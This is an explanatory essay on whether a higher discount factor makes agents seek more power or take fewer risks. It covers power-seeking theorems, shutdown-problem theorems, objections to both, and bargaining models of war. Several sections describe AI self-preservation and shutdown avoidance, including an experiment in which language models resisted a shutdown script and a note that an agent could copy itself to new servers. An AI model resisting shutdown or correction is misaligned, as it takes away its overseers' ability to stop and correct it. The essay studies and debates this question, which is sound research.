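# Does greater patience make an agent seek more power or take fewer risks?

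## What patience, power and risk mean in this question

In economics and decision theory, patience is how much weight an agent gives to later outcomes. Two simple arguments link it to power, with opposite conclusions. Power gained today stays useful for as long as it lasts, so an agent that cares about the distant future should want it more and give up more to get it. But a bid for power that could destroy the agent also risks the whole of the long future it cares about.

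Both arguments rest on the fact that a patient agent values a long future highly. Their different conclusions must therefore come from what the agent has to do to gain power and what happens to it if the attempt fails.

### The discount factor

The usual measure of patience is the discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. It is the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now. A reward two steps away has weight γ², a reward three steps away γ³, and so on. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent as much as an immediate one when γ = 0.9, and about 90 percent as much when γ = 0.99. The sum of the weighted rewards is the present value of the stream, which is the single immediate reward the agent would accept in exchange for it.

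If an agent receives 1 unit now and 1 unit at every later step forever, the present value of that stream is V = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …, where γ is the discount factor. Everything after the first unit is the same stream delayed by one step, so V = 1 + γV, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ only slightly, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore increases the stream's value tenfold, from 10 to 100.

An agent's continuation value is the discounted worth of everything it expects if it survives and carries on as now. For an agent receiving 1 unit per step, this is the same 10 if it is less patient or 100 if it is more patient (9 or 99 if the present unit is already in hand). The less patient agent would gain 10 from a lasting second unit per step and lose 10 if destroyed. For the more patient agent, both figures would be 100.

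A discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. According to the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, steps need not be fixed intervals of real time. If a step is a day, an agent with γ = 0.99 values a reward one year away at only about 2.5 percent of the same reward now, which few people would call patient.

*Discounting, Values, and Decisions* (Quah and Strulovici, 2013) defines what makes one agent more patient than another, even when their discounting changes over time. An agent is more patient if the ratio of its discount weights to the other's never falls as the delay grows. This means that whenever the less patient agent prefers the later of two payments, the more patient agent does too. If both agents have constant discount factors, the more patient one has the higher γ. Risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the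 same average, is a separate property that the definition doesn't involve.

### Hazard, lifespan and mortality

Agents may also discount the future because they might die before the reward comes. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) credits the economist Irving Fisher with drawing attention to this reason.

Let h be the background hazard, the chance per step that something ends the agent even if it takes no risks of its own. A reward one step away then arrives with probability 1 − h and has weight γ if it arrives, so its overall weight, called the effective discount factor, is γ(1 − h). The stream of 1 unit per step is then worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). With γ = 0.99 and a hazard of 5 percent, the effective factor is 0.9405 and the stream is worth about 16.8 units, compared with 100 without the hazard. An agent with γ = 0.95 and a hazard of 1 percent has the same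 effective factor, so the two agents can't be distinguished by how they choose between rewards that stop when they die.

Discounting can arise without any preference for early rewards. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, treats γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. An agent that adds up its rewards without discounting until the process stops has an expected lifetime of 1/(1 − γ) steps, and it expects the same total reward as a discounting agent that lives forever. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives the same link in continuous time. A constant hazard rate λ gives a probability e^(−λt) of surviving to time t, so γ = e^(−λ), which approaches 1 as the hazard rate falls to zero and 0 as it grows.

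That derivation requires a known, constant hazard, and human mortality is not constant. Under a constant hazard, an agent that has survived another step can expect just as much further life as before, whereas a person can expect fewer further years at eighty than at twenty.

A long life and a patient taste therefore have similar effects, but an agent can often reduce its hazard, whereas it usually takes its tastes as given. This matters for power because power can make an agent safer, and only an agent with some patience of taste gains much from safety. For an agent with γ = 0.99, cutting the hazard from 5 percent to 1 percent per step would raise the value of a stream of 1 unit per step from 16.8 to about 50. For an agent with γ = 0.5, the same cut would add less than a tenth of a unit.

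The formula also assumes that nothing counts after the agent's end. Someone who works for a dynasty or a church may care a good deal about what happens later, and would then lose less by dying than the formula implies, provided that others carry on the work.

Mortality matters here because people have limited time to gather and use power, and an artificial agent might not. Power usually takes time to yield benefits. In an example from MIT's notes, a reward of 5 is one step away and a reward of 100 is two steps away. With two steps left, the agent should head for the 100, and with one step left, it should take the 5. An old person is in the position of the agent with one step left. A program has no natural lifespan and can run for as long as somebody maintains the machines. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, lists copying itself to new servers among the ways a capable agent could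 prevent people from turning it off.

How much a longer expected life raises the value of the future depends heavily on how strongly an agent prefers earlier rewards for their own sake. A person who faces a hazard of 2.5 percent a year has an expected forty years left, and an artificial agent that faces 0.1 percent has a thousand. If neither has such a preference, a stream of 1 unit a year is worth 40 to the person and 1,000 to the agent. If both have a yearly γ of 0.97, the values fall to about 18 and 32, so a twenty-five-fold difference in expected lifespan makes less than a twofold difference in value. Artificial agents are also not assured a long life, because developers can switch them off or replace them. A system due for replacement within the year has less expected time left than most people do.

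### Three behaviours under one name

Power, in this debate, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives money as an example of power and a person under physical restraint as an example of its absence. Many behaviours count as seeking power under this broad definition. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) includes self-preservation, along with gaining resources, information and cognitive enhancement, because an agent has at least some power to pursue its goals while alive and none once dead. Turner and colleagues likewise count survival as power-seeking relative to dying. This usage is coherent, but it groups together three behaviours that patience may affect differently.

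Safe accumulation means gaining resources or options by steps that do not risk the agent's destruction, such as saving or learning a skill. The agent gives something up now for a later benefit, so one would expect a more patient agent to do more of it. Quah and Strulovici prove this for a large class of models in which the agent's wellbeing rises with a single quantity, such as its wealth or its stock of capital. In these models, a more patient agent puts more effort into raising that quantity, has more of it at every moment, and waits longer before giving up the project.

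Outside that class the result can fail. Consider a project that gives a reward of 1 now and a loss of 1.05 at the next step, where the agent must either decline the project or complete it. At γ = 0.9 the project is worth 1 − 0.945 = 0.055, so the agent accepts. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 1 − 1.0395 = −0.0395, so the agent declines. The less patient agent stays in longer because it gives less weight to the later loss.

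Avoiding shutdown protects an agent's continuation value without adding to what the agent has, and continuation value can be negative. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. An agent that expects to lose 1 unit at every step has a future worth −100 at γ = 0.99, so it has reason to try to get the button pressed.

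An agent can also avoid shutdown without accumulating resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models resisted shutdown and went on to answer more problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. They gathered no resources beyond what the task required. It is doubtful that they were protecting their own existence, because a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Trying to finish the task would explain their resistance at least as well.

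Conversely, an agent can accumulate resources while being nearly indifferent to when it stops. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad also describes, trained agents in small grid games to collect coins efficiently for however long the game lasted, without tending to make it longer or shorter. Thorstad objects that this indifference makes the agents forgo many coins, because they lengthen the game only about half the time even when a longer game offers many more.

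A risky grab, such as a coup, is an attempt to gain much more power at once that destroys the agent or ends its influence if it fails. The alternative is to hold back and keep one's present position. Both opening arguments apply to a risky grab, because success improves every later step and failure removes them all.

Evidence about milder forms of power-seeking does not establish whether an agent would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for almost any purpose, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Tarsney is more willing to predict behaviour from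 the usefulness of power, though mainly for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. In many other situations, he argues, one cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants.

The answer may differ between behaviours. A ruler who fills the treasury, doubles the palace guard and starts no wars is both seeking power in the broad sense and avoiding risk, and patience could explain all three choices.

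### The Markov decision process

Much of the formal work on artificial agents uses a model called the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a set of actions. For each state and action, it gives a numerical reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters.

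*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting, but searching on low charge may drain the battery, and then someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

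A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as searching when the charge is high and recharging when it is low. A policy is optimal if no other policy gives a higher expected discounted reward from any starting state. The value of a state under a policy is the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and V = 1 + γV above is its simplest case. According to MIT's notes, when the process has no fixed end, some optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same state, however much time has passed. An agent following that policy therefore does not become more cautious or more reckless over time.

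In the model, shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. A flat battery is not terminal for the robot, because someone rescues it, and it loses a fixed 3 units. Without rescue, it would lose its continuation value, which could be 10 cans or 100 depending on γ.

The effect of patience is the change in the optimal policy as γ rises while the states, probabilities and rewards stay the same. One can compute this change for any single reward function. Turner and colleagues instead work out which actions are optimal for most of the reward functions an agent might have. Their measure of power, written POWER, is the value that an optimal agent could obtain from a state, averaged over many reward functions and rescaled so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1. They prove that agents which maximise their long-run average reward, the limiting case of complete patience, tend to avoid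 shutdown. They only conjecture that very patient agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

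## The view that patience increases power-seeking: theorems about artificial agents

Several theorems about idealised artificial agents support the view that patience makes an agent seek more power, though patience plays different roles in them. The theorems by Turner and colleagues that apply to the widest range of environments assume a completely patient agent. In Thornley's, patience determines how much an agent would sacrifice to control its own shutdown.

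### POWER and "most reward functions"

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s at discount factor γ as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the state's value to an agent that acts optimally from then on, and E is the average over a chosen range of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent can no longer affect. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into a kind of average reward per step.

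Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A terminal state then has a POWER of 0.5 at every discount factor γ, because the agent gets the same reward forever and that reward averages 0.5. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to a second state and stay there, the first state's POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, again at every γ. If the agent can visit the second state for only one step at a time, the first state's POWER falls as γ rises, from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1, because a patient agent also takes account of the steps it must spend back in the first state. Greater patience therefore doesn't automatically give a state more POWER, though it can still change whether a state with high POWER is worth reaching.

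These figures depend on the range of reward functions. If only the terminal state carried a reward, it would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that don't depend on which states carry which rewards. They take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. They say an action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of the resulting functions favour it as favour any other action.

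For example, suppose an agent cares only about which of four states it ends up in, one of which is shutdown, and the states are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards, 6 give the 3 to shutdown and 18 give it to another state, so staying on is optimal under most of them. This count weights every assignment equally. It does not estimate how likely developers are to produce an agent with a given goal, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some assignments may be likelier than others.

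### Which results depend on patience

Proposition 6.9 in Turner and colleagues' paper holds at every discount factor but requires a strict symmetry. An agent might have to choose between a small room and a large one, with no other way into either. If everything it could do in the small room can be matched step for step in the large room by swapping state labels, then entering the large room is optimal for at least as many reward functions as entering the small one. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, so if all rewards have the same distribution and each room has one entrance, the two rooms are equally likely to be the better choice. At any γ above 0, the large room can be more likely to be the better choice.

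Such symmetries are hard to satisfy because a discounting agent cares when it arrives as well as where, so one extra corridor can break the match. Theorem 6.13 avoids this by assuming that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, which is the case γ = 1. This agent compares only the states, or cycles of states, where it could stay indefinitely, so its route to them does not matter. If one set of these destinations contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither shares any states with the destinations outside them, the agent ends up in the larger set for at least as many reward functions as in the smaller one.

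Corollary 6.14 extends this to shutdown. For most reward functions, an average-reward agent does not settle permanently in a given state if it could settle in others. It can't leave a terminal state, so it has to avoid entering one. In the video game Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of long-run outcomes possible. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most assignments of rewards to the game's states, including many unrelated to the usual score.

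Lemma 5.3 partly extends these conclusions to agents that discount the future, whose γ is below 1. It shows that a state's POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it still does at discount factors close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. The lemma does not show which actions these agents would choose, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect what is optimal for an average-reward agent with what is optimal for a very patient one. Their claim about gathering resources remains a conjecture, and they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking disempowers other agents.

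None of these results implies that the incentive to seek power rises steadily with γ. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that the ranking of states by POWER stops changing once γ is high enough. The thesis also describes an environment where, at low patience (γ = 0.12) and for one particular distribution of rewards, the route through the state with less POWER is optimal with a probability of about 0.91.

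### A worked example with delay and danger

The following example is not from any of these papers. An agent can go left or right. Left leads in one step to a permanent state. Right leads in one step to a hub, from which the agent moves to whichever of three permanent states has the highest reward. Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Let L be the reward of the state on the left, H the reward of the hub, and M the highest reward among the three permanent states on the right. Counting from the next step, going left is worth L/(1 − γ) and going right is worth H + γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that right is better when (1 − γ)H + γM is greater than L. Because L is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability of this equals the average of (1 − γ)H + γM. H averages 0.5 and M averages 0.75, so

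P(right is optimal) = 0.5(1 − γ) + 0.75γ = 0.5 + 0.25γ.

Going right is optimal with a probability of 50 percent at γ = 0, 62.5 percent at γ = 0.5 and 75 percent at γ = 1. The hub has a POWER of 0.75 at every discount factor, compared with 0.5 for the state on the left. Going right is therefore POWER-seeking for every agent, but the hub delays the benefit, and only a patient agent gives it much weight. The delay also breaks the symmetry that Proposition 6.9 requires, but Theorem 6.13 does apply. The 75 percent at γ = 1 matches the theorem's method of counting permanent states, since the best of the four lies on the right in three cases out of four.

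Now suppose that going right is dangerous. With probability f, the move fails and leaves the agent forever in a state with a reward of 0. This multiplies the value of going right by 1 − f, and the probability that right is optimal becomes (1 − f)(0.5 + 0.25γ). Right stays the likelier choice only if

f < 1 − 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25γ).

The limit on f rises from 0 at γ = 0 to 0.2 at γ = 0.5 and one third at γ = 1. So in this example, a more patient agent will accept worse odds when it takes a risk to gain more options.

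Most of that increase comes at low and moderate patience. Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, the limit rises only from 31 to 33 percent, although a steady income becomes ten times as valuable. Greater patience raises the value of both the future the agent would lose if the move failed and the future it would gain if the move succeeded, in nearly the same proportion. In gambles between two lasting income streams, the discount factor can cancel out completely. At this level of patience, the number of options matters more than further patience. With nine permanent states on the right instead of three, the limit at γ = 1 would be 44 percent. It could never exceed 50 percent, because the highest possible reward is only twice the average reward on the left.

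### Short-term POWER and the end of hurry

An impatient agent may also seek power, but of a kind it can use sooner. When γ is close to 0, a state's POWER depends on how many other states the agent can reach from it in a single step. Turner suggests that impatient agents might tend to gather this short-term POWER, and very patient ones long-term POWER. A change in patience can reverse which of two moves counts as seeking power. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go up, go down or stay where it is. Going down gives the most POWER when γ is near 0, but going up gives more than going down when γ is near 1.

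Turner also proves that at γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no other action is more POWER-seeking than staying. POWER at γ = 1 measures what the agent can achieve in the long run, however long it takes to get there. An agent that stays can still make any of its moves later, while moving now may close off some possibilities. By this measure, an heir who can take the throne at any time has at least as much POWER before taking it as after.

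The agent may still have to move eventually, because the reward it wants may lie elsewhere, but it has little reason to hurry. Postponing a lasting gain by one step halves its present value at γ = 0.5 but reduces it by only 1 percent at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues also show that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a very patient agent, then, only steps that are hard to reverse can change POWER much.

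The same theory that links complete patience to avoiding shutdown also gives a patient agent a reason to delay seeking more power, but only if the opportunity stays open and nothing ends the agent while it waits.

### Agents that learned their goals in training

The theorems above describe agents that choose optimally, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including random choice and learning from experience. The extended results apply to procedures that are retargetable, which roughly means that changing the procedure's goal can easily change which outcomes it picks. Retargetability doesn't require any particular discount factor.

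Patience matters again when this idea is applied to shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that has learned some goal in training and then meets a new situation, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead to states it has never visited. Its behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals, which may assign different values to the new states. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had found a case of this in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

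Krakovna and Kramar's proof starts with any goal for which shutdown is the best choice, and swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the other reward many times. If the discounted number of visits to the other state is greater than 1, shutdown is no longer the best choice after the swap. If n states meet this condition, then for every goal that leads the agent to shut down, at least n goals lead it to avoid shutdown. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

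Raising γ lets states farther away pass the test. If a state is d steps away and the agent can remain there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(d−1)/(1 − γ). A state ten steps away passes once γ exceeds about 0.82, and one a hundred steps away passes once γ exceeds about 0.97. With one state that passes, at least half of goals are guaranteed to favour avoiding shutdown, and with nine, at least 90 percent are.

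Of the theorems so far, this one comes closest to showing that shutdown avoidance increases with patience. However, n/(n + 1) is only a lower bound on the share of goals, so the actual share need not rise each time the bound does. The bound also stops rising once every state the agent could keep returning to has passed the test.

The result depends heavily on how the model rewards shutdown. Turner and colleagues let a terminal state give its reward at every later step. An agent that shuts down at once then receives the shutdown reward 1/(1 − γ) times, after discounting. No state could have more discounted visits than that, so the swapping argument would fail for every distant state at any γ below 1. Giving the reward once makes sense if the agent's goal concerns its own future activity, but giving it at every step may be the better model if the agent cares about the condition of the world,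 which continues after it shuts down.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Otherwise, repeated visits could mean repeated losses, and greater patience could make shutdown more attractive. They also assume that the agent cannot return to any state it knows from training, and that training selects at random among the compatible goals.

### What a patient agent would pay to control its shutdown

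Thornley starts from an agent's preferences rather than counting reward functions. His First Theorem concerns an agent that can interfere with its shutdown button without giving anything up. Under several conditions on how it forms and acts on its preferences, the agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers to keep running, and try to get it pressed if it prefers to shut down.

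The Second Theorem gives a reason to expect such preferences in useful agents. Suppose an agent whose job is to discover facts prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. Compare six short runs, in which it discovers zero to five facts, with six long runs with the same range. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences cover every pair of options and are consistent, it can be indifferent between the runs in at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it has a reason to influence whether it is shut down.

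Neither of these theorems involves patience, which matters only when interfering with the button uses resources, such as time and computing power, that the agent could otherwise spend on its work. Thornley's Third Theorem is an argument against relying on this loss of resources to make the agent leave the button alone.

He represents each possible future as a list of numbers, which measure how far the agent achieves its goals at each step. The list ends with "shutdown" if someone presses the button. The main assumption, Minimal Patience, is that the agent is willing to trade an earlier benefit for a later one in at least one case. With only two steps, and a future ⟨i, j⟩ in which the agent gets i and then j, the assumption has two parts:

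- The agent prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. It would give up e at the first step to gain ke at the second.
- The agent prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. It would not take an extra e at the first step if that meant losing le at the second.

Suppose that the agent prefers to keep running, so it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. It also prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. If its preferences are transitive, it must then prefer ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, shutdown⟩. It is therefore willing to give up e at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.

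The argument also works in reverse. An agent that prefers ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩ must also prefer ⟨i, shutdown⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩, so it will give up an extra e to shut down. An agent that is indifferent between ⟨i, j⟩ and ⟨i, shutdown⟩ will make both kinds of sacrifice, depending on the trade it faces.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. The agent would give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. It needs very little patience to have this preference, since a discount factor of 0.5 is enough if each fact is worth the same.

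A more patient agent will give up more now for the same later benefit. Suppose that an agent has a constant discount factor γ and that shutdown would deprive it of 1 unit per step from step 10 on. It would then give up at most γ^10/(1 − γ) units now to prevent the shutdown, which is about 3.5 units at γ = 0.9 and 90 units at γ = 0.99. If the agent instead expected to lose 1 unit at each of those steps by continuing to run, it would give up the same amounts to cause the shutdown. Patience increases how much the agent will give up, but whether it does so to prevent or to cause shutdown depends on what it expects from the future.

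In the theorem, the agent sacrifices near-term reward. The theorem does not cover attempts that might get the agent destroyed, so it cannot show that a patient agent would take greater risks to keep running.

A deterrent that works on one agent may fail on a more patient one. Suppose developers train an agent to dislike interfering with its button as much as losing 20 units. In the example above, this aversion would stop an agent with γ = 0.9 but not one with γ = 0.99. Thornley doubts that developers could currently confirm that such an aversion was strong enough. He also doubts that they could make it general enough, since an agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training. A more patient agent would give up more to find other methods.

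Thornley also considers making agents less patient. At γ = 0.5, the agent in the example would give up only about 0.002 units to prevent the shutdown. It would also give a reward ten steps away a weight of only about 0.001, making it of little use for long projects. He calls the approach promising, but it works only if the agent would always have to give up more to interfere than it is willing to, and every increase in patience that makes the agent more useful also raises the amount it is willing to give up. He has since worked with Carissa Cullen and others on a different approach, training agents to be neutral about how long they run.

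### Objections about goals, training and requests

Thorstad does not dispute the proofs. His objections concern what they imply about the agents that people are likely to build.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that counting how many reassignments of an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown reveals little about how a particular agent will behave. For example, an agent might assign a reward of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to everything else. Most reassignments of these rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the rewards it has. If shutdown is one step away and gives its reward at every later step, this agent will choose it at any discount factor above 0.

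The count would still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad thinks this is often implausible. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doubts that a different upbringing could easily have swapped these numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of reassignments that favour a crime, but it hardly makes a crime more likely. Turner and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

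Thorstad's other main example replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each one, it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make agents safe just by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would turn down the offer because it sees that these states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

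This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the count as a probability, because the number of states is partly the modeller's choice. If we split the permanent state on the left of the worked example into three, each one step away and with its own random reward, the advantage of going right disappears at γ = 1, and left becomes the more likely choice at every lower discount factor. Patience favoured the right-hand side only because that side offered more states. The objection is weaker against a claim about one agent with known goals, since we can work out what that agent would do without counting reward functions.

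Thorstad does not challenge the step from Corollary 6.14 to shutdown avoidance, but he sees a large gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering people. An agent that wants to keep its options open may have no reason to take everyone else's resources. He cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. The conjecture about resources would have to show that an agent that avoids shutdown would also disempower people, which a discount factor close to 1 does not show by itself.

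In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal one, because earlier experience has taught them about theft. Current models also learn general features of situations, so a model that refuses to steal a garden snake will probably refuse to steal an albino one. If training similarly teaches an agent to respect shutdown requests, the guaranteed share n/(n + 1) no longer describes how likely it is to resist, even if patience makes n very large. Thorstad allows that current training may include too few shutdown requests, which would make the kind of failure Krakovna and Kramar describe more likely.

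Thorstad objects that Thornley's First Theorem leaves out the request itself. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but prefers to obey when he says to drop it. A request may similarly change an artificial agent's preferences if the agent cares what people want. It may also change the agent's beliefs, since people who urgently ask an agent to stop probably have evidence that carrying on would do harm.

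Thorstad does not apply this objection to the Third Theorem, but the example above can be extended to include the effect on beliefs. An agent with γ = 0.99 expects to gain 1 unit per step from step 10 on, so it would give up as much as 90 units to prevent a shutdown at that step. Suppose an urgent request persuades it that carrying on has a 10 percent chance of making it lose 20 units per step instead, because it cares about the harm it would do. Its expected reward falls to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 units per step, and it would now give up as much as about 99 units to ensure the shutdown. An agent with γ = 0.9 would give up only about 3.8, so patience strengthens the motive to comply in an agent that believes the warning and cares about the harm.

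An agent that is indifferent to the harm would not change its mind in this way, and patience would still make resistance more attractive to it. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophic resistance has to defend the assumption that agents will be this indifferent. In his view, the difficulty of making agents do exactly what people want is not enough to support that assumption.

Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, in response to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument from 2024. He agrees that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions, including that the agent maximises, or has learned to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards. His own model uses finite decision trees in which the agent cares only about the final outcome, and he argues that power is still useful for a wide range of goals.

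Tarsney's model also treats every reassignment of values among the outcomes as equally likely, to represent ignorance about what the agent wants. It therefore doesn't show that trained agents will have the goals that make power attractive. He cares about the default because developers may find it hard to be confident, before they release an agent, that training has removed it. He is unsure how hard this will be.

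The model has no discount factor. An agent that wanted a single result, and did not care when it happened, could still find power useful, so the general case for power-seeking does not depend on how an agent discounts future rewards.

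## The view that patience makes conflict more likely: models and experiments on rivals

The theorems about artificial agents describe a single agent in an environment with fixed rules. Economists and political scientists have studied two rivals who want the same thing and can each fight for it. Several of their models imply that rivals who care more about the future are more likely to fight, because victory may remove an opponent for good, while peace between rivals who don't trust each other means paying for arms in every later period.

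War in these models is a risky way to gain power, since the winner takes everything and the loser gets nothing from then on. It is surprising that patience would make war more likely, because defeat is worse for a side that values the future more.

### Armed peace or a decisive war

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, set out a simple version of the argument. In each period, two sides, A and B, compete over a prize worth Y, such as the income from a territory. They spend eA and eB on arms to maintain their claims, then either divide the prize or fight over it. If they fight, the winner gets only a share φ of that period's prize, and the rest is lost. The winner also gets the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms, because the loser can't challenge it again.

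If there were only one period, the sides would have no reason to fight. They have already bought their arms when they decide whether to fight, and fighting would only shrink the prize. Each side would do better to take a share of the undamaged prize equal to its chance of winning.

With later periods to consider, we can compare what the two sides would get between them. If they settle in every period, they share Y each time but have to buy arms again from the next period on:

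Settling = Y/(1 − γ) − γ(eA + eB)/(1 − γ).

If they fight, φY survives this period, and the winner then gets Y in every later period without buying arms:

Fighting = φY + γY/(1 − γ).

Subtracting one from the other shows that fighting is worth more when

γ(eA + eB)/(1 − γ) > (1 − φ)Y.

The left side is the present value of all the arms that war would make unnecessary. The right side is what war destroys. Solving for γ gives McBride and Skaperdas's condition for conflict:

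γ > Y(1 − φ) / (eA + eB + Y(1 − φ)).

In the model, comparing the two sides' combined payoffs from fighting and from settling is enough, because A can offer B part of each period's prize to keep the peace. The least B would accept rises with B's chance of winning, B's spending on arms and the discount factor. A will offer that much only if the two sides together are better off settling.

Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms, and fighting destroys 30. The threshold is 30/(60 + 30), or one third. At γ = 0.25, the present value of both sides' future arms spending is 20, which is less than the 30 that war would destroy. At γ = 0.75, it is 180.

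The condition doesn't depend on either side's chance of winning, because patience adds as much to what the winner gains as to what the loser forgoes. If arms cost nothing, the threshold would be 1, and rivals with γ below 1 would never fight. Patience leads to war in this model because war saves money on arms, and the saving lasts while the destruction happens only once. The calculation assumes that both sides care only about average results. A side that was risk-averse enough would still settle.

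McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this logic may help explain long civil wars. Civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average, by which time each side should have a fair idea of the other's strength. They add that people in ethnic and religious conflicts often value the future highly, because they identify with the future of their group or hope for salvation. This is plausible, but they do not measure anyone's patience. People who expect salvation may also fear death less, which would make them more willing to fight whether or not they are patient.

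### Patient rivals buy more arms

Rivals can usually choose how much to spend on arms, and McBride and Skaperdas extend the model to allow this. In the simplest case, a side's chance of winning equals its share of all the arms. Each side then spends a quarter of the total value of victory:

e = ¼ × (φ + γ/(1 − γ)) × Y.

With a prize of 100 and destruction of 30, each side would spend 17.5 on arms at γ = 0, 42.5 at γ = 0.5 and 92.5 at γ = 0.75. At γ = 0.75, the two sides would therefore have to spend a total of 185 in every period to share a prize of 100. Patience now favours war in two ways. It raises the amount the sides spend on arms in each period, and it gives more weight to the periods in which they would have to spend it.

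Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, showed that rivals can waste more when they value the future more. The "shadow of the future" is the weight of future dealings in a present decision. In their model, waste also rises with the rivals' initial resources, how fast those resources can grow, and the effectiveness of conflict. The rivals have no option to settle, so the result is about how much they waste, not whether they start a war.

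For each side alone, buying arms is a kind of safe accumulation. But when two equal rivals both do it, neither gains an advantage. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the rivals spend the same amount as each other at every discount factor and always have an even chance of winning.

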